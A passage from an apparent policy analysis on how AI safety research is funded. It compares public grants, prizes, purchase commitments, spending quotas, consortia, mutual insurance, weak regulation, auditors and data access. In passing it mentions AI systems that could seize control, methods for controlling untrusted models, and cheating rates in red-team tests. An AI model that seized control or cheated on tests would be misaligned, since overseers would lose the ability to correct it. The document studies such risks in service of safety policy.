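Much public research supplies better methods, which make safety cheaper. For example, a company might value its tenth unit of safety at 10 and its twentieth at 5, with values falling smoothly between them. If each unit costs 10, the company buys 10 units and spends 100. If a public technique halves the cost, the company buys 20 units, twice as much safety, and still spends 100.

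A shared benchmark can encourage companies to do more safety research by making it easier to see which fixes help. Anthropic's automated researchers relied on such benchmarks, and without them the company might have done less of that work.

The argument also changes when there are several companies. Suppose a leader would do 10 units of safety work, a follower 4 and a laggard none. Outsiders then publish work worth 5 units, and all three companies use it.

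| | Own work before | Own work after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Follower | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Laggard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Company work falls from 14 units to 5. Total effort falls even with the 5 public units included, yet one company is as safe as before and the other two are safer. If the most careless developer is the most likely to cause a disaster, that is a large gain. Cheating rates varied widely in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that some developers have plenty of room to catch up.

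This depends on the laggard using the research. Adopting a published method still takes staff and computing power, and a company that did no safety work may not bother. It is also unclear how the leader would respond once its rivals caught up. It might do more to keep its reputation as the safest, or it might decide that safety no longer set it apart.

People who make the substitution argument reply that public work saves money for every company that uses it, and that companies can spend the savings on more capable AI. They concede that the effect is small because safety budgets are small. Saving a few million dollars on safety should hardly affect how fast a company with $122 billion builds its next model, though saving scarce computing power might matter more.

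A company may also care about safety for its own sake, in which case it could move the money it saved to other safety work. Under the argument, such savings count as a benefit if the company would use them well.

Research in other fields gives limited support to the fear that public funding replaces private spending. In 2000, Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of studies and found that about a third reported public research money displacing private money. They considered the evidence mixed and many of the studies poorly designed. In a stronger study from 2019, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used quirks in how the American government ranks medical grant applications, and found that an extra $10 million of public funding led to 2.7 more private-sector patents, which suggests that public science gave companies more to work on. However, medical grants mostly pay for basic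 research, while the argument about AI concerns work close to a finished product.

The second part of the argument is that visible failures make companies, governments and the public take AI risks more seriously. Research that prevents small failures would remove that pressure, so companies and governments might do less later. This is somewhat plausible, since a lawsuit and OpenAI's talks with Goodfire followed the break-in. But it requires donors to accept real harm now in the hope of a wise response later, and a frightened government may respond badly. The reasoning also stops applying once AI systems could seize control, because the first serious failure might then leave no chance to respond. Its supporters accept that methods for controlling untrusted models would be very important by that stage.

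Neither objection applies much to threat research. Companies have little commercial reason to produce public warnings, so donors who fund them are mostly not replacing company spending. A convincing laboratory demonstration can also raise awareness without anyone suffering a real incident.

Substitution would also make it harder to judge companies by what they fund. If donors paid for threat research and companies therefore left it alone, company spending would look distorted even though the research was getting done. If donors instead paid for refusal training, companies could cut their own spending on it and look less commercial without any change in their motives. To judge a company's spending, we need to know what everyone funds and what each funder would have funded without the others.

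### What better accounts would show

A company's total safety spending doesn't show which kinds of research it favours, and even the total depends on what counts as safety. A company might spend $900 million on preference tuning, $50 million on interpretability, $30 million on evaluations and $20 million on threat research. If all the tuning counts, safety spending is $1 billion and tuning makes up 90% of it. If only 5% of the tuning is judged to have a safety purpose, the total for the same work is $145 million and tuning makes up 31%. Any rule requiring companies to devote a fixed share of spending to safety would face the same problem.

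For its accounts of safety research to be useful, a company would need to list staff time, computing power and outside grants separately for each kind of research. It would explain how it divided the cost of work that serves both safety and product quality, and use the same rule every year. It would include unpublished projects, at least in broad categories, and separate tests required by law or its own policy from research it chose to do. An auditor could check the confidential details without publishing them.

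Records of the requests that managers turned down would be the most revealing evidence, because a budget shows how much a team received but not whether it could have used more. If managers granted 80% of safety teams' requests for computing power for preference tuning but only 20% of those for interpretability, that would be direct evidence that they favoured preference tuning. The rejected proposals might still have been weaker, so a reviewer would need to compare projects of similar quality. The reports about OpenAI's superalignment team are valuable because they describe such refusals, but they give no comparable record for other teams.

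With accounts from several years, researchers could also test the substitution argument. When a large fund such as the Alignment Project begins to support some topics and not others, they could check whether companies then cut back on the topics it chose. They would have to allow for the possibility that the fund had picked topics companies were already leaving.

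## Remedies and the evidence for them

A remedy can increase the amount of safety research without improving the mix. If a government paid half the cost of every kind of safety work, companies would do more of all of it but would still have the strongest reasons to choose work that helps their products. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, a uniform subsidy made the mix worse. To correct the mix, a remedy has to favour the work that companies have least reason to fund, such as public warnings, shared tests and long-term alternatives to current training methods.

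### Grants for work that companies avoid

Grants pay for research directly, so nobody has to sell the result. In *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest call for governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps that Delaney and colleagues identified: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Delaney and Guest both work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank behind the count of 80 company papers.

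A list of neglected areas goes out of date quickly. Since 2024 Anthropic has published more threat research, and the Hugging Face break-in has given companies a reason to study agents that act together. A funder who followed the 2024 list today might pay for work that companies have already begun.

A funder choosing between projects needs to estimate how valuable each one is and how likely someone else is to do it. Suppose one project is worth 10 but has an 80% chance of going ahead without the grant, and another is worth 5 but has only a 10% chance. On average the grant adds 2 to the first and 4.5 to the second, so the less valuable project is the better choice. The answer could change if a company would do the first project in secret, because the grant would then also get the results published. Funders have to guess at these chances, since companies don't publish the proposals they turn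 down.

Medicine offers some evidence that public grants lead to more private innovation, but nobody seems to have measured whether grants for AI safety change what companies fund.

Governments could also subsidise companies directly. Tsoy finds that if the businesses that rent a model do some safety training of their own, subsidising them makes the finished products safer, while subsidising the model's provider may only shift the work to the provider. If the provider already does all the safety training, the subsidy should go to the provider.

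### Paying for results

A prize funder describes a result and pays whoever achieves it, so it doesn't have to guess in advance which researchers will succeed, as a grant-maker does. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system's answers reflect the information it has, even when a false answer would look better to its trainers. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The contest produced many ideas for little money, but none solved the problem, so the judges had to reward promising proposals instead.

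An advance purchase commitment goes further by creating a market. The funder promises to subsidise purchases of a product that meets a published standard, so the developer earns money only if people use it. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Many of the children who needed them lived in countries that could not pay much. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and the scheme began in 2009.

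Companies that joined had to offer vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they received about $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply. There was enough money to pay the extra $3.50 on about 430 million doses. Most of the payment depended on countries ordering the vaccine, so a vaccine that met the standard but that no country wanted would have earned little.

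The table compares this scheme with an invented commitment for a tool that finds hidden faults in AI models.

| Term | Pneumococcal vaccine | Tool for auditing AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Required result | Cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious cases in a region, including three named strains | Find 90% of hidden faults, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of sound models |
| Who checks | An independent committee, relying on the World Health Organization's review | An independent laboratory, using models the tool's makers have never seen |
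| What triggers payment | Countries order doses | AI developers use the tool before a release |
| Later price | No more than $3.50 a dose | A fixed maximum fee for ten years |

The second row is much harder for AI. The laboratory could build model organisms with known faults and keep them secret. But if the tool found 95 out of 100 faults, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would still extend down to about 89%, just below the target. The laboratory would also need to test about 300 sound models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1%. It would have to know that those models were sound, which nobody can yet establish.

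Faults that researchers plant may also be easier to find than accidental ones. A funder could reduce this risk by withholding half the money for two years and paying it only if the tool still worked on newer models. Even then, developers might tune the tool to the kinds of fault the laboratory favours.

One comparison favoured the vaccine scheme. In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than coverage with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Kremer had helped develop the idea of these commitments, so he was not a neutral judge. The two vaccines also differed in other ways.

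The first two suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, had nearly finished developing their vaccines when the donors made their pledge. The scheme is therefore stronger evidence that a commitment can get an existing product to more people than evidence that it can produce a new one. A similar commitment would suit a safety method that works in the laboratory but that developers are slow to adopt. Threat research would be a poor fit, because the commitment would have to specify dangers that nobody has identified yet.

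### A third of the research budget

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty other researchers published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in the journal *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

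If the law applied such a quota to every company, none would fall behind its rivals by complying, so the quota would address underinvestment in a way that voluntary spending can't. Its weakness is that it depends on how safety is defined.

Suppose a company spends $9 billion a year on research and describes $300 million of it as safety research. A one-third quota would require $3 billion. The company also spends $2.7 billion of its research budget on preference tuning, reducing factual errors and checking whether its agents finish their tasks. If it reclassifies all of this as safety research, it meets the quota without hiring anyone or running any new experiments. It could do so without lying, because all three activities make its models somewhat safer.

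Companies have responded this way to a similar rule in China, which gives large tax cuts to firms whose research spending exceeds a set share of their sales. In a 2021 study, Zhao Chen and colleagues used tax records to show that many firms reported just enough research to qualify. They estimated that about a quarter of the reported research was other spending relabelled as research. The rest was real, so the policy did have some effect.

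A stricter definition that excluded everything that improved a product would also exclude interpretability research that both explained a danger and helped engineers fix a fault. A government could instead set separate minimums for evaluations, interpretability and threat research. It would then have to set each minimum without an agreed benchmark for what society needs, and revise the figures as the science changed. Companies could also reduce the amount the quota required by moving ordinary development out of their research budgets.

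A safety-spending quota that companies met honestly would do some good even if it didn't change how they divided the money. In the small economic model, a profit-seeking firm put about 89% of its safety budget into preference tuning and 11% into threat research. If a quota raised that budget from $300 million to $3 billion and the split stayed the same, spending on threat research, the neglected area, would rise from $33 million to $330 million. Its share of the budget would still be too small.

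### Consortia and competition law

Companies can also share the cost of research that each would prefer others to fund. Suppose a piece of threat research costs 6 and is worth 2 to each of four companies. All four would gain by paying 1.5 each. A consortium makes this possible if every company joins and pays its full share.

Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing industry body, is far from ready to police its members. To do that, competitors have to trust each other, agree about which risks matter and stay within competition law.

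American law doesn't forbid joint research. Since 1984 courts have had to weigh its benefits against any harm to competition, and partners that notify the government face lower damages if they lose a case. Sharing a test for dangerous abilities is therefore unlikely to be a legal problem by itself. An agreement about prices or release dates would be far riskier.

A consortium can also slow progress on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled the case. As long as no carmaker introduced a cleaner engine first, none would lose customers to a rival. AI companies that controlled safety research together could have a similar reason to avoid discoveries that would cost them money.

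Even a well-run consortium may not increase the total amount of research. Fourteen American chip companies founded Sematech in 1987 with government help. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that it reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year, probably because they no longer repeated each other's work. Learning as much for less money would be a good result, unless the aim is more research.

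### Would compulsory insurance pay for research?

Trout proposes a law that would make developers pool their research. He works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund his study. The law would require a few leading developers to insure themselves against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Each policy would cover at least about $2 billion. A developer could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insured only its parent company.

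Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse most policies much above $500 million. Developers would then have a reason to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurers to offer joint cover at a higher price.

A mutual that insured every leading developer would save money from research that made a disaster less likely at any of them. Individual developers normally have less reason to fund such research, because some of the benefit goes to other developers. The mutual could also require its members to use what it learned. Trout points to studies, including one of housing insurance in Switzerland, in which insurers with a monopoly invested more in preventing losses.

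As an invented example, suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and each has a $2 billion policy. A research project would reduce that chance by a tenth at all five. The mutual would save $10 million a year in expected claims, while five separate insurers would save $2 million each. If the project cost $5 million a year, only the mutual would fund it.

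But the project would save society $500 million a year, fifty times as much as it would save the mutual. If it cost $50 million a year, the mutual would turn it down too. Pooling solves spillovers between developers, but it does nothing about harm above the policy limit, which is almost all of the harm in the worst disasters.

Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and collects good practices. They also set up a mutual insurer. Operators must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's policies, and the institute's inspections help set the premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

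The history of nuclear power supports shared inspections backed by the state better than it supports the idea that an insurance mandate would pay for new research. Operators already had liability insurance before the accident, and from 1975 they also had to share the cost of a major accident at any other operator's plant. Neither arrangement led them to form a mutual until the accident happened. The institute has also relied on government regulators, who can revoke a licence.

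Insurance would probably distort the mix of safety research in its own way. Trout expects it to encourage methods for controlling untrustworthy agents, tests for dangerous abilities and possibly interpretability. He doesn't expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to their customers' existing products, so safety by design would remain neglected.

When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they usually compare its precautions with common practice in its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could reduce claims by keeping that standard low, and might oppose research that would raise it. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

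Insurers would also struggle to set prices, because they have no record of past AI catastrophes. They could still require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do, but a poor choice of precautions would misdirect research money.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A legal minimum for safety gives firms a reason to do work that their customers would not pay for. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows with a formal model that a weak rule can have the opposite effect. In the simplest version, a provider builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The two firms first agree how to divide the revenue. The provider then does some safety work, and the specialist adds more. Revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, but each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety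 it adds.

The effect is clearest when every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and the firms share the revenue equally. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety. The product's total safety is then 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator makes the specialist responsible for reaching at least 0.49, a level of safety the product already exceeds. The provider then knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 whatever the provider does, so it stops doing safety work and its profit rises to 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work and earns only about 0.005. The finished product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

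A weaker rule would reduce safety more. With these figures, the model's formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, a fall of up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the firms divide the revenue, as long as both get a share, some weak rule of this sort makes the product less safe. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot make the product less safe than it would be without a rule.

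Rules for both firms can work much better. If the provider has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms would not manage this without a law to bind them, because once the provider had done its share, the specialist would earn more by breaking its promise to bring the product up to 1.

Tsoy models one provider serving several competing businesses and finds that minimum safety requirements don't backfire. A requirement that the businesses would have met anyway changes nothing, and a higher one makes the finished products safer. Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their model's simplified costs and less direct treatment of competition and bargaining.

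The two models differ in how firms respond when the provider does less safety work. In Tsoy's model, the businesses make up any shortfall even when no rule requires it, so the product's safety does not fall to a weak legal minimum. In Laufer and colleagues' simple model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount however little the provider has done, so a provider that stops work can lower the product's safety to the minimum. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its fees after doing its safety work, so it can charge the businesses for part of what that work saves them.

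Neither model has been checked against real contracts. One test would be to find an industry with new safety rules for businesses that use AI and see whether model providers then do less of the relevant training. If they do less and their customers make up for it, Tsoy's account is closer to the truth.

In Tsoy's model, rules for providers can also fail to make the finished products safer, because the businesses do less safety training when an audit forces the provider to do more. The products become safer only if the audit requires more safety than the businesses would have achieved anyway. If it requires too much, the provider may leave the market.

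Both models assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule. In practice a regulator would have to rely on particular tests, and companies would have the strongest reason to fund whatever raised their scores on those tests.

### Auditors, evaluators and lawsuits

The White House has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

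1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

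The companies have since agreed on deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each has until 31 December to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. As of 6 December, none of these deadlines had passed, and no date had been set for the auditors to finish their work.

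The accord should increase demand for monitoring and evaluations, including at companies that have done little of either. It gives them less reason to fund long-term interpretability research or to publish warnings. It also lets each company hire its own auditor, so a company can still choose a lenient one. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If that board chose the auditors, companies could not select lenient ones themselves.

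One proposed remedy is the SAFE AI Act, a draft law that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. On 4 December it was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

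Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for fees, but they would need enough skill and computing power to find faults that the companies missed. They might also lose their independence if many hoped to work for the companies later.

Liability makes every kind of protective research more attractive to firms, but in the small economic model a firm had to be liable for half of the harm before threat research was as profitable as preference tuning. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay, though Trout came to think that competition distorts developers' choices at least as much as this limit does.

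To keep lawsuits from discouraging threat research, lawmakers could, for example, stop claimants from using a company's voluntary safety research as evidence of negligence, while still making the company pay for any harm its models caused.

### Letting outsiders see how people use AI

Some important research doesn't happen because the people willing to do it lack the data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* proposes giving outside researchers and auditors structured access to records of AI systems in use. The records would include logs of what the systems did, business figures and the data used to train or adapt the models. Outsiders now rely mostly on incident databases, public tests and collections of conversations that are old or too heavily summarised.

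Companies already use software that records how their systems behave, so they could offer researchers access through a standard interface. The paper suggests legal protection for companies that take part, because doing so might expose them to lawsuits. If the protection were too broad, people harmed by the systems might lose their claims.

Access to AI companies' internal data could make academic research a better substitute for the work that companies avoid. There is a partial precedent in the European Union, where approved researchers have been able to request internal data from very large online platforms since October 2025. The evidence that access would help in AI is indirect, and a lack of data may be only part of the reason so few papers study real-world use. A pilot scheme could test this by comparing changes in what researchers work on after they gain access with changes among similar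 researchers who have none.

Conversations with chatbots contain medical details, business secrets and confessions. Removing names may not hide who the users are, and removing more may hide the harm that researchers want to study. A company that chose which records to release could leave out the worst ones, so an auditor would have to check the selection.

Research on dangerous abilities needs a different kind of access. *AI labs can boost external safety research* (2024) discusses "helpful-only" models, which companies have trained to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders can use these to study what a model can do without first getting past its refusals. A January 2025 update to the post lists an OpenAI programme that gave safety testers early access to models. Such programmes are useful, but a company can end them or exclude its critics.

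Neither the four layers of the White House accord nor the reported measures in the SAFE AI Act would give academics a right to records of real use.

### How the remedies compare

The ratings of evidence in this table concern each remedy's effect on safety research, not its general popularity or its success in other fields.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
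| Grants | Valuable work with little product value | Moderate in medicine, little in AI safety | May pay for work that companies would have done anyway |
| Prizes | Funders can't tell who will succeed | Weak; one contest produced ideas but no solution | Judges must be able to recognise success |
| Purchase commitments | A useful result has no paying customers | Fairly good for nearly finished vaccines, none for AI safety | A flawed test could reward a tool that doesn't work |
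| Spending quotas | Too little safety research in total | Weak; Chinese firms increased research but also relabelled spending | Companies can count product work as safety |
| Research consortia | Each company waits for another to pay | Mixed, from other industries | Members may hold back research together |
| Compulsory mutual insurance | Research by one developer benefits its rivals | Suggestive, mainly from nuclear power | The insurer ignores harm above the policy limit |
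| Minimum safety rules | Firms neglect harm to outsiders | Theoretical models that disagree | A weak rule for the wrong firm may reduce safety |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Companies judge their own safety | Too early to assess | Companies choose their auditors and can't be forced to comply |
| Liability and government evaluators | Companies escape the cost of harm and prefer easy tests | Mostly theoretical | Fear of lawsuits may discourage threat research |
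| Access to data on real use | Willing researchers lack records | Indirect | Privacy, and selective disclosure by companies |
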